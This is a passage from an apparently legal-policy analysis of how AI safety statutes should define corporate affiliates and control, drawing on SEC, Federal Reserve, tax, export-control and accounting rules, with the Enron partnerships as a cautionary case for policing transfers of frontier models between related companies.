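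The Federal Reserve, which supervises companies that own banks, adopted a more detailed system in 2020. By statute, an investor with 25% or more of any class of voting shares has control. Below that level, the Federal Reserve presumes control if the investor's other ties to the company are strong enough, and it takes less to trigger the presumption as the shareholding rises. These are the main triggers:

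| Investor's share of votes | Seats on the board | Business with the investor, as a share of the company's revenue or expenses | Senior managers in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Half or more | No trigger | No trigger |
| 5% to 9.99% | A quarter or more | 10% or more | More than one, or the chief executive |
| 10% to 14.99% | A quarter or more | 5% or more | More than one, or the chief executive |
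| 15% to 24.99% | A quarter or more | 2% or more | Any |

Any one trigger is enough for a presumption of control. An investor with at least 5% of the votes triggers it by also holding a contractual right that significantly restricts the company's major decisions, which would cover the fund's veto over Lab's budget. An investor with a third of a bank's total equity also triggers the presumption, even if many of its shares carry no votes.

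This system would suit AI companies in one respect, because their big investors are often also their suppliers. If a cloud company held 6% of a lab's votes and the lab spent 10% of its budget on that company's servers, the Federal Reserve's approach would presume control. That may be too strict, because training costs so much that the presumption would apply to almost any cloud company with a modest voting stake, and the parties would have to rebut it repeatedly. A drafter could keep the sliding scale but raise the thresholds for business dealings.

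The Federal Reserve's rule also counts shares that don't exist yet. Under the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an instrument that can convert into a variable number of voting shares counts as the largest number it could become. Suppose a fund holds 10 of a lab's 100 voting shares and a note that could convert into up to 20 more. Counting the note, the fund has 30 of 120 shares, or 25%, and so has control. Without this rule, the fund could stay at 10% for as long as it put off converting the note.

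### Investors who act together

In the earlier example, five funds each owned a fifth of Lab and none controlled it. If the five agreed on how to vote, they could replace the whole board.

Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act deals with this problem for listed companies. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares must disclose it. If investors act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of shares, the law treats the group as one person that owns all its members' shares. Four funds with 4% each would have nothing to disclose separately, but as a group they would have to disclose 16%. The SEC explained in 2023 guidance that shareholders don't form a group merely by exchanging views about a company. They may form one if a large investor tells others about its coming disclosure so that they can buy shares first, and they then buy them.

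If the five funds coordinate their votes, New York's "acting in concert" wording arguably makes them one person that controls Lab, in which case their revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold. SB 53 has no such wording, so California's Attorney General would have to argue that "or otherwise" in the SEC's definition of control covers shared power.

Section 13(d) could help a New York court decide what "acting in concert" means, but copying the whole test would cover too many investors. Investors in private startups commonly sign a voting agreement promising to elect each other's nominees as directors. If that made them a group, the investors in almost every venture-funded lab would count as its affiliates. A better rule would cover only investors who agree on how to run the lab, for example on its budget, its chief executive or whether to release a model.

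### The FRONTIER Act's missing parent

Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's phrase "through an intermediary" excludes a parent that owns a lab directly from the lab's affiliates. Only "very large" developers need a licensed outside assessment. A developer is very large if it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Suppose a lab spends $12 billion on AI and has $200 million in revenue, and a parent with $300 billion in revenue owns it directly. On this reading, the parent's revenue doesn't count, so the lab is large but not very large and doesn't need the assessment.

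Lab and Sister might still be affiliates on the same reading, because one could call Parent the intermediary that connects them. The bill would then count Sister's revenue but not Parent's, which is probably unintended. The bill also uses "entity" where the states use "person", so a founder who personally controls a lab may not be an affiliate.

The same definition of an affiliate appears in the June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Between June and July, the sponsors rewrote the size thresholds but did not correct the definition. As of September 2026, the House's record of the bill showed no action after its referral to committees on July 23, and no later text.

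A court could avoid the literal result by reading the phrase as "even through an intermediary". But the bill's rulemaking section doesn't give the Under Secretary of Commerce express power to redefine an affiliate, so Congress should correct the definition. The sponsors could restore the states' wording, change "entity" to "person", and add the SEC's definition of control.

### Who controls OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's companies?

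OpenAI's structure shows why a law might define affiliates by control instead of ownership. When the company restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the for-profit business, and Microsoft held about 27%. But the Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business, so it has control under the SEC's definition despite its minority stake.

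Presumptions work less well here. If all the shares carried equal votes, the Investment Company Act would presume that both the Foundation and Microsoft had control. The arms-export rule would presume it only for Microsoft, which had the larger stake but not the right to appoint the board. If OpenAI then increased the total number of shares by a tenth by selling new ones to other investors, the Foundation would drop to 23.6% and Microsoft to 24.5%. Both presumptions would disappear, though nobody's power over OpenAI had changed much. OpenAI has raised large sums since the restructuring, so the real percentages are probably lower now.

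It is less clear whether Microsoft controls OpenAI in fact. Microsoft has no right to appoint OpenAI's directors, but the October 2025 agreement gave it rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032 and committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of its cloud services. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined an earlier version of the relationship and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had "material influence" over OpenAI, a lower standard than control in UK merger law, but did not control it. One reason was that OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft for computing power. The European Commission also decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

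Those decisions predate the restructuring and apply different laws, so they would not bind an American court. But they are the best evidence available, and they suggest that Microsoft is not OpenAI's affiliate under SB 53. This makes SB 53 stricter for OpenAI in one way, because Microsoft is then a third party. If OpenAI gives it an unreleased model for use in Microsoft's own business, OpenAI has deployed the model and must publish a report. If Microsoft did control OpenAI, OpenAI could argue that the model had stayed within the group.

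Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and Anthropic designed the shares so that the trust would eventually elect a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. A trust that elects most of the board would have control under the SEC's definition, although a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. New York's definition of a person would probably cover the trust, because it includes "any other nongovernmental organization". The trust has little money, so its status would matter mainly if it came to control a second company.

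Anthropic's biggest corporate investors have less power over it than the size of their investments might suggest. Court filings made public in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. The CMA found in November 2024 that Google did not have even material influence over the company. Amazon, which had invested $8 billion by then, also held a minority stake without a board seat. Both investors have some leverage because they supply Anthropic with chips and cloud services, but each has less than it would without the other as a rival supplier. Later investments could have changed this, so a regulator would need to see the current contracts.

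Musk's companies raise the question of whether two companies are affiliates when the same individual controls both. Musk has a majority of the votes in SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, and he also runs Tesla. CustomsMobile's *17 CFR 230.601*, a copy of another SEC rule, specifies that an individual who controls a company is its affiliate. New York's definition of a person includes individuals, and the word normally includes them in California too. SpaceX and Tesla are therefore affiliates in both states if Musk controls Tesla.

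Whether Musk controls Tesla depends on which definition of control a court borrows. The reasoning in *Tornetta* would support finding that he has control with about a fifth of the votes, but Delaware's 2025 amendment would rule that out below a third. Under the SEC's definition, a court could decide either way. SpaceX is a large developer on its own revenue, so counting Tesla's would not change its status. Control would matter if SpaceX gave Tesla a model that nobody else had, because it would affect whether Tesla was a third party.

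### The cost of a flexible test

An investor cannot easily escape a control test by adjusting its share count, because it would have to give up power over the lab. If a rule applied at 25% of the votes, a fund could stop at 24.9% and take a veto over the budget instead. Under the SEC's definition, the votes and the veto both count as evidence of control, and so does an informal understanding about who chooses the chief executive.

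But the test can take a long time to apply. The CMA opened its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 and took 15 months to reach a decision, while the two companies were renegotiating their relationship. A lab whose first internal-use summary is due in three months can't wait that long to learn whether it is a large developer. In practice, the lab's own lawyers will decide, based on contracts that the regulator may never have seen.

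A presumption of control would help most with this problem. A drafter could adopt the SEC's definition and presume control at 25% of the votes, or at a lower share combined with a right to appoint directors or veto major decisions. A company that disagreed could ask the regulator for a ruling, but would have to comply in the meantime. The burden of proof would then fall on the company, which has the relevant contracts.

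The harder problem is that an investor whose control of a lab is doubtful will deny having control when affiliation would make the lab a large developer, and assert it when affiliation would exempt a transfer between them. A single flexible definition allows both arguments. A drafter could use the control test to impose duties, but require a fixed and much larger ownership share before a company can claim an exemption.

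## Defining an affiliate by ownership share, as tax law does

US tax law usually groups companies by share ownership. The arithmetic can be complicated, but a lawyer can do it from the share registers without investigating who actually chose the chief executive. In *Levin v. CIR* (1967), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained why this approach suits family companies. Relatives influence each other informally, and outsiders often can't prove it, so the tax code of 1954 adopted a "reasonable rule of thumb" that counts one relative's shares as another's.

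The Internal Revenue Code, the main federal tax statute, contains several such rules with different percentages. It tends to require a very large holding when companies want the benefits of being a group, and a smaller one when being related would put them at a disadvantage. The drafter of an AI law must likewise decide how large a holding to require for exemptions and for duties.

### The main tests

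Section 1504 of the Internal Revenue Code defines an "affiliated group" of companies, which can file one consolidated tax return so that one company's losses reduce the tax on another's profits. The parent must directly hold at least 80% of a subsidiary's votes and shares worth at least 80% of its total value. Members of the group must together hold that much of each other company in the group. A company that leaves generally can't rejoin for five years, which keeps it from moving in and out to reduce its taxes.

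Section 1563 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Definitions and special rules*, mostly imposes a cost on the companies it groups together. Congress enacted it in 1964, when owners could split one business into several companies and claim a low tax bracket for each. (Sister companies that took turns training a model to keep each under an AI law's computing threshold would be doing something similar.) The section defines a "controlled group", whose members have to share tax benefits like the low bracket. A parent and a subsidiary form one if the parent holds at least 80% of the subsidiary's votes or 80% of its value. Section 1504 requires both for an affiliated group, which makes that group harder to join and a controlled group harder to escape.

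Section 1563 also covers sister companies that have no corporate parent. Five or fewer individuals, estates or trusts must together own more than half of each company, and only the smaller of each owner's stakes in the two companies counts. Suppose one founder owns 70% of a lab and 40% of an advertising company, and another owns 20% of the lab and 60% of the advertising company. The stakes that count are 40% and 20%, which total 60%, so the two companies are a controlled group.

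The section keeps a parent from avoiding the 80% threshold by placing a subsidiary's shares with the parent's own officers. If the parent owns at least half of the subsidiary, the calculation ignores the officers' shares. For example, if Lab had 100 shares, with 70 held by Parent, 20 by Parent's officers and 10 by an outsider, Parent would be treated as holding 70 of the remaining 80 shares, or 87.5%.

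Section 267 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Losses, expenses, and interest with respect to transactions between related taxpayers*, sets a lower ownership threshold. It prevents people from claiming a tax loss on property they sell to someone so closely connected to them that they have effectively kept it. An individual and a company are related if the individual owns more than 50% of the company by value. Two companies are related if they belong to the same controlled group, as defined in section 1563 but with "more than 50 percent" in place of 80%.

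Section 318, the Internal Revenue Code's *Constructive ownership of stock*, contains attribution rules, which treat one person's shares as belonging to another. Other sections apply these rules first and then compare the total with their own percentages. Attribution begins when someone owns at least 50% of a company by value:

- Upward, the owner counts as owning a proportionate part of whatever the company owns.
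- Downward, the company counts as owning everything its owner owns, in full.

A person with an option to buy shares counts as owning them. They also count as owning shares held by a spouse, parent or child, but not by a sibling. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives the example of a father and two sons who each own a third of a company. Each son counts as owning his father's third but not his brother's. Section 267 does include siblings, so under it each son would count as owning the whole company.

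### A chain of 60% holdings

Suppose company A owns 60% of company B, and B owns 60% of company C, with one vote per share. If C pays its shareholders $100, B receives $60, and A's share of that is $36. A's economic share of C is therefore 36%. But A can elect B's board, and B's board decides how to vote B's 60% of C, so A can choose C's directors too.

If company A owns 60% of company B, and B owns 60% of company C, sections 1504 and 1563 link none of them, because 60% is below the 80% threshold. Section 267 links all three, because its test applies to each holding separately and both are above 50%. If A is a person, though, section 267 requires multiplying the holdings, which gives 36%, so A is related to B but not to C. A founder with 60% of B has as much power over C as a company with the same shares would, so there is no reason for an AI law to copy this difference.

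Section 318 also multiplies percentages on the way up, so the result becomes a worse measure of control as chains get longer. After four holdings of 60%, the owner at the top has about 13% of the economic interest in the company at the bottom but can still choose its directors. The tax rules on foreign companies have a simple fix. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia described it in *Altria Group, Inc. v. United States*, a company that owns more than half of another's votes counts as owning all of them. If this rule applied at each link, B would have all of C's votes and A all of B's, so A would count as having 100% of C's votes instead of 36%. A drafter who wants percentages to reflect control could copy this rule.

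### Two equal owners, and 49% with a contract

Lab and the drug company each own exactly half of their joint venture. Under the tax code, the venture is related to neither of them under section 267, which requires "more than 50 percent" ownership, but to both under section 318, which requires "50 percent or more." Equal ownership is common in joint ventures, so anyone drafting an AI rule should choose between these phrases deliberately.

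Suppose a cloud company owns 49% of a lab and has a contract to run it, while hundreds of small investors own the rest. The cloud company makes every important decision but falls below all of tax law's fixed ownership thresholds. The contract would count under the SEC's definition of control, but under the threshold tests it matters only if it includes an option on shares. An option to buy another 2% from the small investors would bring the cloud company to 51%, so a careful lawyer would leave the option out and keep the right to manage.

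| Test | Line | A and C in the 60% chain | Two 50% owners and their venture | 49% owner that runs the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1504, consolidated return | At least 80% of votes and of value | Not linked | Not linked | Not linked |
| Section 1563, parent and subsidiary | At least 80% of votes or of value | Not linked | Not linked | Not linked |
| Section 267, two companies | More than 50% of votes or of value | Linked | Not linked | Not linked |
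| Section 267, individual and company | More than 50% of value | Not linked, at 36% | Not linked | Not linked |
| Section 318, attribution | 50% or more of value | A counts as owning 36% of C | Attribution between each owner and the venture | No attribution |

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business but owns only about a quarter of it, so it would also fall below every ownership threshold in the table.

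### Ownership that lands near a line

With a fixed ownership threshold, a trivial change in shareholdings can have large legal effects. When Parent sells a fifth of Lab to the investment fund, it keeps exactly 80%, say 800,000 of a million shares. If Lab then issues 1,000 new shares to its engineers, Parent's stake drops to 79.92% and Lab leaves the affiliated group, although nobody has gained or lost any power. AI companies often pay staff in shares, so an AI law with an 80% threshold would need some way to ignore these grants. Section 1563 ignores employees' shares if the company or its parent substantially restricts their sale.

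Some companies have met an ownership threshold by changing the voting rights of their shares. The notes to section 1504 describe a subsidiary that joined its parent's group in 1978, after a reorganization of its shares raised the parent's share of the votes from at least 56% to at least 85%. At the time, the test considered voting power but did not require the parent to hold 80% of the total value of the subsidiary's stock. Congress added that requirement in 1984, which made it harder to qualify by changing voting rights alone.

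Even with a precise voting threshold, judges may have to decide how much voting power an owner has when another owner holds a veto. The Journal of Accountancy's *Defining an Affiliated Group* describes the case of Alumax, an aluminum manufacturer owned half by Amax and half by a group of Japanese businesses. The share terms gave Amax 80% of the votes on most matters but let the Japanese owners block some major decisions. The Tax Court held in 1997 that Amax did not have 80% of the voting power, and an appeals court agreed in 1999.

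*United States v. Vogel Fertilizer* (1982) was a dispute over whose shares count toward the 80% ownership then required for sister companies. Arthur Vogel owned 77.49% of one company and most of another. The government wanted to reach 80% by adding the shares of a second investor, who owned part of the first company and none of the other. The Supreme Court rejected this approach. Under final regulations reproduced by Tax Notes, a person's shares count toward the 80% only if that person owns shares in each company. In 2004, Congress dropped the 80% requirement for section 1563's own purposes but kept the requirement of more than 50% in matching shares, so Vogel's two companies would now be a controlled group. Congress kept both requirements for most other laws that borrow the definition, and under those laws the two companies would still be unrelated.

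The clearest cases of deliberate avoidance involve the tax on foreign subsidiaries. A foreign company is "controlled" if US shareholders with at least 10% each together own more than half of it, and those shareholders then owe tax on some of its income even if it pays them nothing. In the 1960s the test counted only votes. Garlock, a US manufacturer, arranged for foreign investors to hold half the votes in its foreign subsidiary so that its own share would not exceed half. The courts rejected this arrangement in *Garlock* (1973) and similar ones by other taxpayers in *Kraus* (1974) and *Koehring* (1978). They relied on a Treasury regulation under which the formal division of votes is disregarded when it doesn't match what *Koehring* called "the reality of control".

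Only the government can use that regulation. The Virginia court describes a taxpayer, Framatome, that had structured a holding to avoid controlled status and later claimed that status for a tax advantage. The Tax Court held the company to the form it had chosen. An AI law could likewise let the regulator look beyond recorded shareholdings while holding companies to the ownership structure they chose, which would help with investors that assert or deny control of a lab as it suits them.

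### Attribution that reached too far

Attribution rules make it harder to hide ownership, but they can also link unrelated owners. Before 1964, section 318 could treat one investor's shares as owned by a joint venture, and then by the venture's other investor. If Lab and the drug company each owned half of their venture, the drug company could count as owning part of Lab's holdings elsewhere. Congress ended this "sidewise attribution" by providing that shares attributed from an owner to a company can't then be attributed from the company to a different owner. A chain of exempt transfers from Lab through the venture to the drug company has the same flaw.

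Congress made a larger mistake with downward attribution in 2017. Until then, section 958(b)(4) prevented a US company from counting as the owner of shares held by its foreign parent. Some multinationals took advantage of this by transferring a majority stake in a US company's foreign subsidiary to the foreign parent, so that the subsidiary no longer counted as "controlled" from the US. Congress repealed the limit in the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act. According to Tax Notes, the legislative history indicates that Congress meant the repeal to apply only to transactions designed to avoid the tax.

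The text of the repeal had no such limit. Whenever a foreign parent owned a US subsidiary and a foreign subsidiary, the US subsidiary now counted as owning the foreign one. That made the foreign subsidiary "controlled", so any other US investor with at least 10% of the group could owe tax on that subsidiary's income. According to Plante Moran's *Section 958* (2023), many investors held shares in controlled foreign companies without knowing it.

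The repeal affected investors such as Altria, a US company that owned about 10.2% of the Belgian brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev. The brewer wholly owned a US subsidiary and some foreign ones. The US subsidiary counted as owning the brewer's shares in the foreign subsidiaries, which made them controlled foreign companies. Altria paid $38,002,682 in tax for 2017 on its part of their income, then sued for a refund, arguing that it controlled neither the brewer nor the subsidiaries. The Virginia court ruled against Altria on September 29, 2025 (Miller & Chevalier, *District Court Strictly Applies Repeal of Subpart F Downward Attribution Rules*). The court called the ownership tests "objective, mathematical questions" and refused to add a control requirement that wasn't in the statute.

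By then Congress had already reversed the repeal. Tax Stringer reports that a tax law signed on July 4, 2025 restored section 958(b)(4), effective for foreign companies' tax years beginning after December 31, 2025. The law also created a narrower rule for the transactions that had prompted the repeal. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Finance Committee Section by Section Title VII*, the new rule applies downward attribution only to a US company that would then count as owning more than 50% of the foreign company. A 10.2% investor like Altria would fall outside it. Congress could have used this narrower rule in 2017 but took eight years to correct the broad one.

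An AI law could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it treated every company as owning what its majority owner owns, and gave a share of Lab's duties to anyone with 10% of the group. Sister would count as owning Lab, and a pension fund with 10% of Parent would share responsibility for models it had no right to inspect. Attribution helps decide which companies' revenue, spending or computing power to add together, but the duties should go to the companies that train the model, run it or direct those who do.

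### The 50% rules in export control and sanctions

The nearest test in technology policy comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports. BIS keeps lists of foreign companies that need a license to receive certain US goods and technology. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains that these restrictions historically did not extend from a company on a list to the companies it owned. A company on a list could therefore try to buy through a subsidiary that was not on one. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025) describes this as the loophole that BIS set out to close.

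BIS published its Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025. The rule extended the restrictions on listed parties to any entity at least 50% owned by one or more of them, as Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains. It added holdings together, so it covered an entity owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another, even if the two never cooperated.

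Ownership by an unlisted company that was subject to the license requirements also counted, according to JD Supra's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*. The rule therefore tested each holding in a chain separately, without multiplying the percentages together. If A was listed, the restrictions reached B and then C, although A's economic share of C was only 36%. With four successive holdings of exactly 50%, they would have reached a company in which the listed owner's economic share was 6.25%.

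The Affiliates Rule was in effect for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal between the US and China, though the suspension applies to all countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), issued in November, extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the same deal. As of early December 2026, the rule is not in effect, and it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

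The rule was suspended because of trade diplomacy, so its suspension is little evidence of whether a 50% line works. Fenwick notes a practical problem during the six weeks, which was that many exporters couldn't readily find out who owned their customers. The rule made this the exporter's responsibility. An exporter that knew a customer had a listed owner, but not how much that owner held, had to find out or apply for a license.

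BIS modeled its rule on a much older one at the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers financial sanctions. When sanctioned people or companies together own 50% or more of an entity, directly or indirectly, the entity is automatically sanctioned too. The consequences are harsher than under the BIS rule, which requires a license, because the Treasury generally freezes the entity's property and bans most dealings with it. Under the Treasury's guidance, only ownership triggers the automatic rule. If a sanctioned person runs a company through a contract but owns 49% of it, the company is not automatically sanctioned, although the Treasury can still list it by name.

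The Treasury looked beyond ownership when it negotiated with En+, a Russian energy and metals group. It had sanctioned the company by name in 2018, along with its main owner, Oleg Deripaska. Deripaska reduced his stake from about 70% to just under 45%, below the 50% threshold. But the Treasury also limited his votes to 35% and required a board with a majority of independent directors before it lifted the sanctions on the company in January 2019. It evidently thought that a holder with 45% could still control the company.

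Both 50% rules extend restrictions from an owner to the companies it owns, but not to its parent or sister companies. If an AI law did the same and applied Lab's duties to anything Lab owned half of, it would cover the joint venture but miss both Parent and Sister. A drafter could instead start from the top of the group, and BIS recently did something similar. Its rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China or certain other places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A test based on the ultimate parent covers sister companies because they share that parent. It works less well for a joint venture with two equal owners, unless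 the drafter specifies whether it has two ultimate parents or none.

### The flexible test that tax law keeps in reserve

Tax law also uses a broader test of control alongside its fixed ownership thresholds. Section 482 lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reallocate income between businesses that the same interests own or control, so that profits match what unrelated parties would have agreed to. The Treasury's regulations define control as any kind of control, direct or indirect, whether or not it is legally enforceable. What matters is whether control exists in practice, and the regulations presume it does if someone has arbitrarily shifted income from one business to another. The cloud company with 49% of a lab and a contract to run it would probably meet this definition, and A would clearly control C.

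Two equal owners can also meet it. In *B. Forman Co. v. Commissioner* (1972), two unrelated department stores in Rochester, New York, each owned half of a company that developed a shopping center, and both lent it money without interest. The Tax Court found that the stores did not control the company under section 482, but the Second Circuit reversed because they had acted together toward a common goal. On that reasoning, Lab and the drug company would control their venture whenever they ran it together, regardless of the result under a 50% ownership threshold.

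Section 482 makes the rules somewhat less certain for companies, but the fixed ownership tests still settle most questions. The IRS needs section 482's flexible control test mainly when ownership percentages don't match how the companies behave. An AI law could similarly use a fixed ownership threshold for ordinary cases and add a control test that only the regulator can invoke.

The main difficulty is that a safety review that comes two years late can't prevent what a model did in the meantime, whereas the IRS can audit an old return and collect the missing tax with interest. An AI regulator would therefore need to apply its reserve test in advance, by notifying two companies that it will treat them as affiliates from a stated date. A company that kept its stake at 49% could then avoid the duties only until the notice took effect.

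## Policing dealings between related companies

Once a rule identifies Lab and Sister as affiliates, it has to specify how it treats dealings between them. Unrelated companies refuse terms that would hurt them, but related companies often have no reason to refuse, because the same owners gain either way. Lab could sell Sister a patent for a dollar, or hand over a frontier model without checking who can copy it.

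Securities, banking and tax law police dealings between related companies in four main ways: they make the companies disclose the dealing, treat the companies as one, limit or forbid the dealing, or change its terms afterward. Many of these rules cover "related parties", which include affiliates and also people such as directors and their relatives.

### Disclosing the dealing

Item 404 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules for listed companies, requires a company to describe any dealing above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest (eCFR, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*). Related persons are mainly directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of the votes, and the immediate families of all these people. The company must name the person, explain the interest and give the approximate amounts. Suppose Lab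 were listed and paid $2 million a year to a data supplier. Lab would have to disclose the payments if one of its directors owned 30% of the supplier, but generally not if the director and Lab's other related persons together owned less than 10%.

Item 404 also requires a company to describe how it approves such dealings and to identify any that bypassed the procedure. The SEC enforces the item. For example, it charged Shift4 Payments, a payment processor, with failing to disclose payments to relatives of its executives and directors, and the company settled.

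Accounting standards add a broader duty. ASC 850 in the United States and IAS 24 internationally require financial statements to describe material dealings with related parties, including affiliates. ASC 850 also bars a company from claiming that it dealt on arm's-length terms (those unrelated parties would have agreed to) unless it can substantiate the claim. But a group's consolidated accounts can leave out dealings between its own members. This exception makes sense for investors, because Parent's shareholders neither gain nor lose when Lab pays Sister. An AI regulator does want to know about these handovers, so a drafter who borrows from the accounting standards should omit the exception.

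A company can disclose its deals with related parties and still tell readers little about them. At Enron, the Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, chief financial officer Andrew Fastow ran two partnerships that did more than 20 deals with the company between June 1999 and June 2001. He made at least $30 million from the partnerships. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) found in *Report of Investigation*, an inquiry for Enron's board, that the company's filings disclosed the partnerships and many facts about the deals, but were "obtuse" and didn't convey what was going on. Enron also asserted in the filings that the terms were reasonable compared with deals between unrelated parties, apparently without any factual basis. Fastow's department had substantially influenced the wording.

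The inquiry had no power to compel testimony, and Fastow mostly declined to talk. But its criticism of the filings didn't depend on testimony, because the filings were public.

An AI law could require Lab to report each transfer of a frontier model to an affiliate. A price threshold wouldn't work, because Lab can give Sister the model for nothing. Any transfer of the model's weights should trigger a report. For access to the model, the law could set a threshold based on computing power or on what the model is allowed to do in Sister's systems, so that Lab needn't report every login.

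The Enron filings are a good reason to have companies answer fixed questions about dealings with affiliates. A company could truthfully write that "Lab provided certain AI capabilities to an affiliate on customary terms" without giving a regulator any useful information. On a form, the regulator could ask for the date, the recipient, whether Lab sent weights or opened access, which safeguards it removed, and what the model can reach. Following Item 404, the regulator could also ask whether the transfer bypassed Lab's own review. Someone outside the team that wanted the transfer should fill in the form.

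### Treating the group as one company

Consolidated accounts add up a group's assets and debts and cancel whatever its members owe each other, so a parent can't hide a loss by selling a bad asset to its own subsidiary. But if a company can set up a business that counts as outside the group, it can move debts there and record profits on its dealings with that business.

Enron did this with "special purpose entities", businesses created for a particular transaction. Powers and colleagues explain that, under the accounting convention of the time, a company could treat such an entity as independent if an outside owner controlled it and invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, with that money at risk throughout. The 3% figure came from 1990 guidance on leases. An entity with $100 million in assets needed $3 million from an outsider, and Enron could arrange the other $97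 million as debt.

Chewco was the most important of these entities. In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, California's public pension fund, formed a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI. Because the two had joint control, Enron left JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS so that CalPERS would invest in a larger partnership, but Enron needed a new partner to avoid consolidating JEDI. It helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, set up Chewco to buy the CalPERS stake.

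Chewco paid $383 million, so an outsider needed to put about $11.5 million at risk. Kopper invested $125,000. Barclays, a bank, lent almost all the rest of the supposed equity, and $6.6 million in cash secured those loans. Barclays could hardly lose the secured part, so the outside equity at risk was well below the required 3%. Enron kept Chewco and JEDI off its books anyway. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether this was carelessness or self-interest, because Kopper and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, declined to discuss it with them.

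In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997. The correction covered Chewco and a smaller entity with the same defect. According to Oil and Gas Investor, Chewco accounted for about 80% of the part of the correction that came from entities with this defect. The table gives the effect on each full year.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Reduction as a share | Debt added |
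|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | 27% | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | 19% | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | 28% | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | 10% | $628 million |

Enron broke the 3% rule, but the rule was also weak. With about $6.6 million more in real outside equity, Chewco would have met the 3% test, and Enron would have had a decent argument for keeping $711 million of debt off its 1997 balance sheet, although Kopper's job at Enron would still have raised doubts about outside control. An AI law would have the same weakness if it treated a company as independent whenever an outsider held a small stake.

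In 2003 the US accounting standard-setter replaced the 3% convention with an interpretation called FIN 46, which it revised that December as FIN 46R. The revised rule presumed that equity below 10% of assets was too little. An undercapitalized entity went on the books of whoever would bear most of its expected losses or receive most of its expected gains. Banks still kept large investment vehicles off their books by calculating that outside investors bore most of the expected losses. In December 2007 Citigroup had to rescue its vehicles and took on $49 billion of their assets.

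A 2009 revision, now part of ASC 810, added a requirement of power over the entity to the test. A company must consolidate such an entity if it can direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and is exposed to potentially significant losses or gains. The test resembles the SEC's definition of control but is more specific, because it concerns the activities that matter most in that business rather than management in general.

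The AI counterpart is to treat the group as one developer. The law would add Lab's training operations to Sister's, so splitting the training would no longer keep both below the threshold. Sister's advertising work would count as the developer's internal use, so Lab could no longer argue that the handover was neither deployment nor internal use.

The ASC 810 approach would also cover a developer that Lab doesn't own. Suppose a friendly investor holds all the shares of a new company, but Lab lends it the money for training, chooses the training plan, and gets first use of the model. An ownership test would treat the new company as independent, but the ASC 810 approach would count its training as Lab's because Lab has power over the company's most important activity.

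Three changes would make the accounting test fit better:

- ASC 810 requires both power and financial exposure. An AI law should probably drop the exposure condition, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Whoever directs the training should be responsible even if they stand to lose nothing.
- When two owners truly share power, ASC 810 may assign the entity to neither, much as Enron and CalPERS each left JEDI unconsolidated. For the joint venture between Lab and the drug company, an AI law should name one owner as responsible or make both responsible.
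- Consolidated accounts cancel internal dealings. If an AI law did the same, Lab's transfer of weights to Sister would disappear from view as soon as the law treated them as one developer. The group needs a single set of duties and a record of where each copy went.

### Limits and bans

Section 17 of the Investment Company Act generally bans people and companies affiliated with an investment fund from selling property to it, buying property from it or borrowing from it. The ban exists to stop a fund's manager from unloading bad investments on people who have no say in the purchase. Affiliates can apply to the SEC for an exemption, which requires the SEC to find that the terms are reasonable and fair and that nobody is overreaching.

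In banking law, the Federal Reserve's *Section 23A. Relations with affiliates* caps a bank's total loans, asset purchases and similar dealings with any one affiliate at 10% of the bank's capital, and with all affiliates combined at 20%. Loans to affiliates also need collateral worth 100% to 130% of the loan, depending on the collateral's quality. The Federal Reserve says the rules are meant to limit the bank's risk and to keep it from passing on to affiliates the benefit of its federal subsidy, a large part of which is deposit insurance. Without limits, a bank could use government-insured deposits to fund an affiliate's risky investments.

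Section 23A also makes it harder for a bank to avoid the caps by sending money to an affiliate through an outsider. The bank's dealing with an outsider counts as a dealing with an affiliate "to the extent that the proceeds" benefit the affiliate or go to it. If the bank lends $50 million to a builder, who spends $30 million of it on land owned by the bank's affiliate, $30 million counts toward the caps.

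The rules are stricter for low-quality assets, such as loans with overdue payments. A bank may not buy one from an affiliate unless it committed to the purchase, after an independent credit evaluation, before the affiliate acquired the asset.

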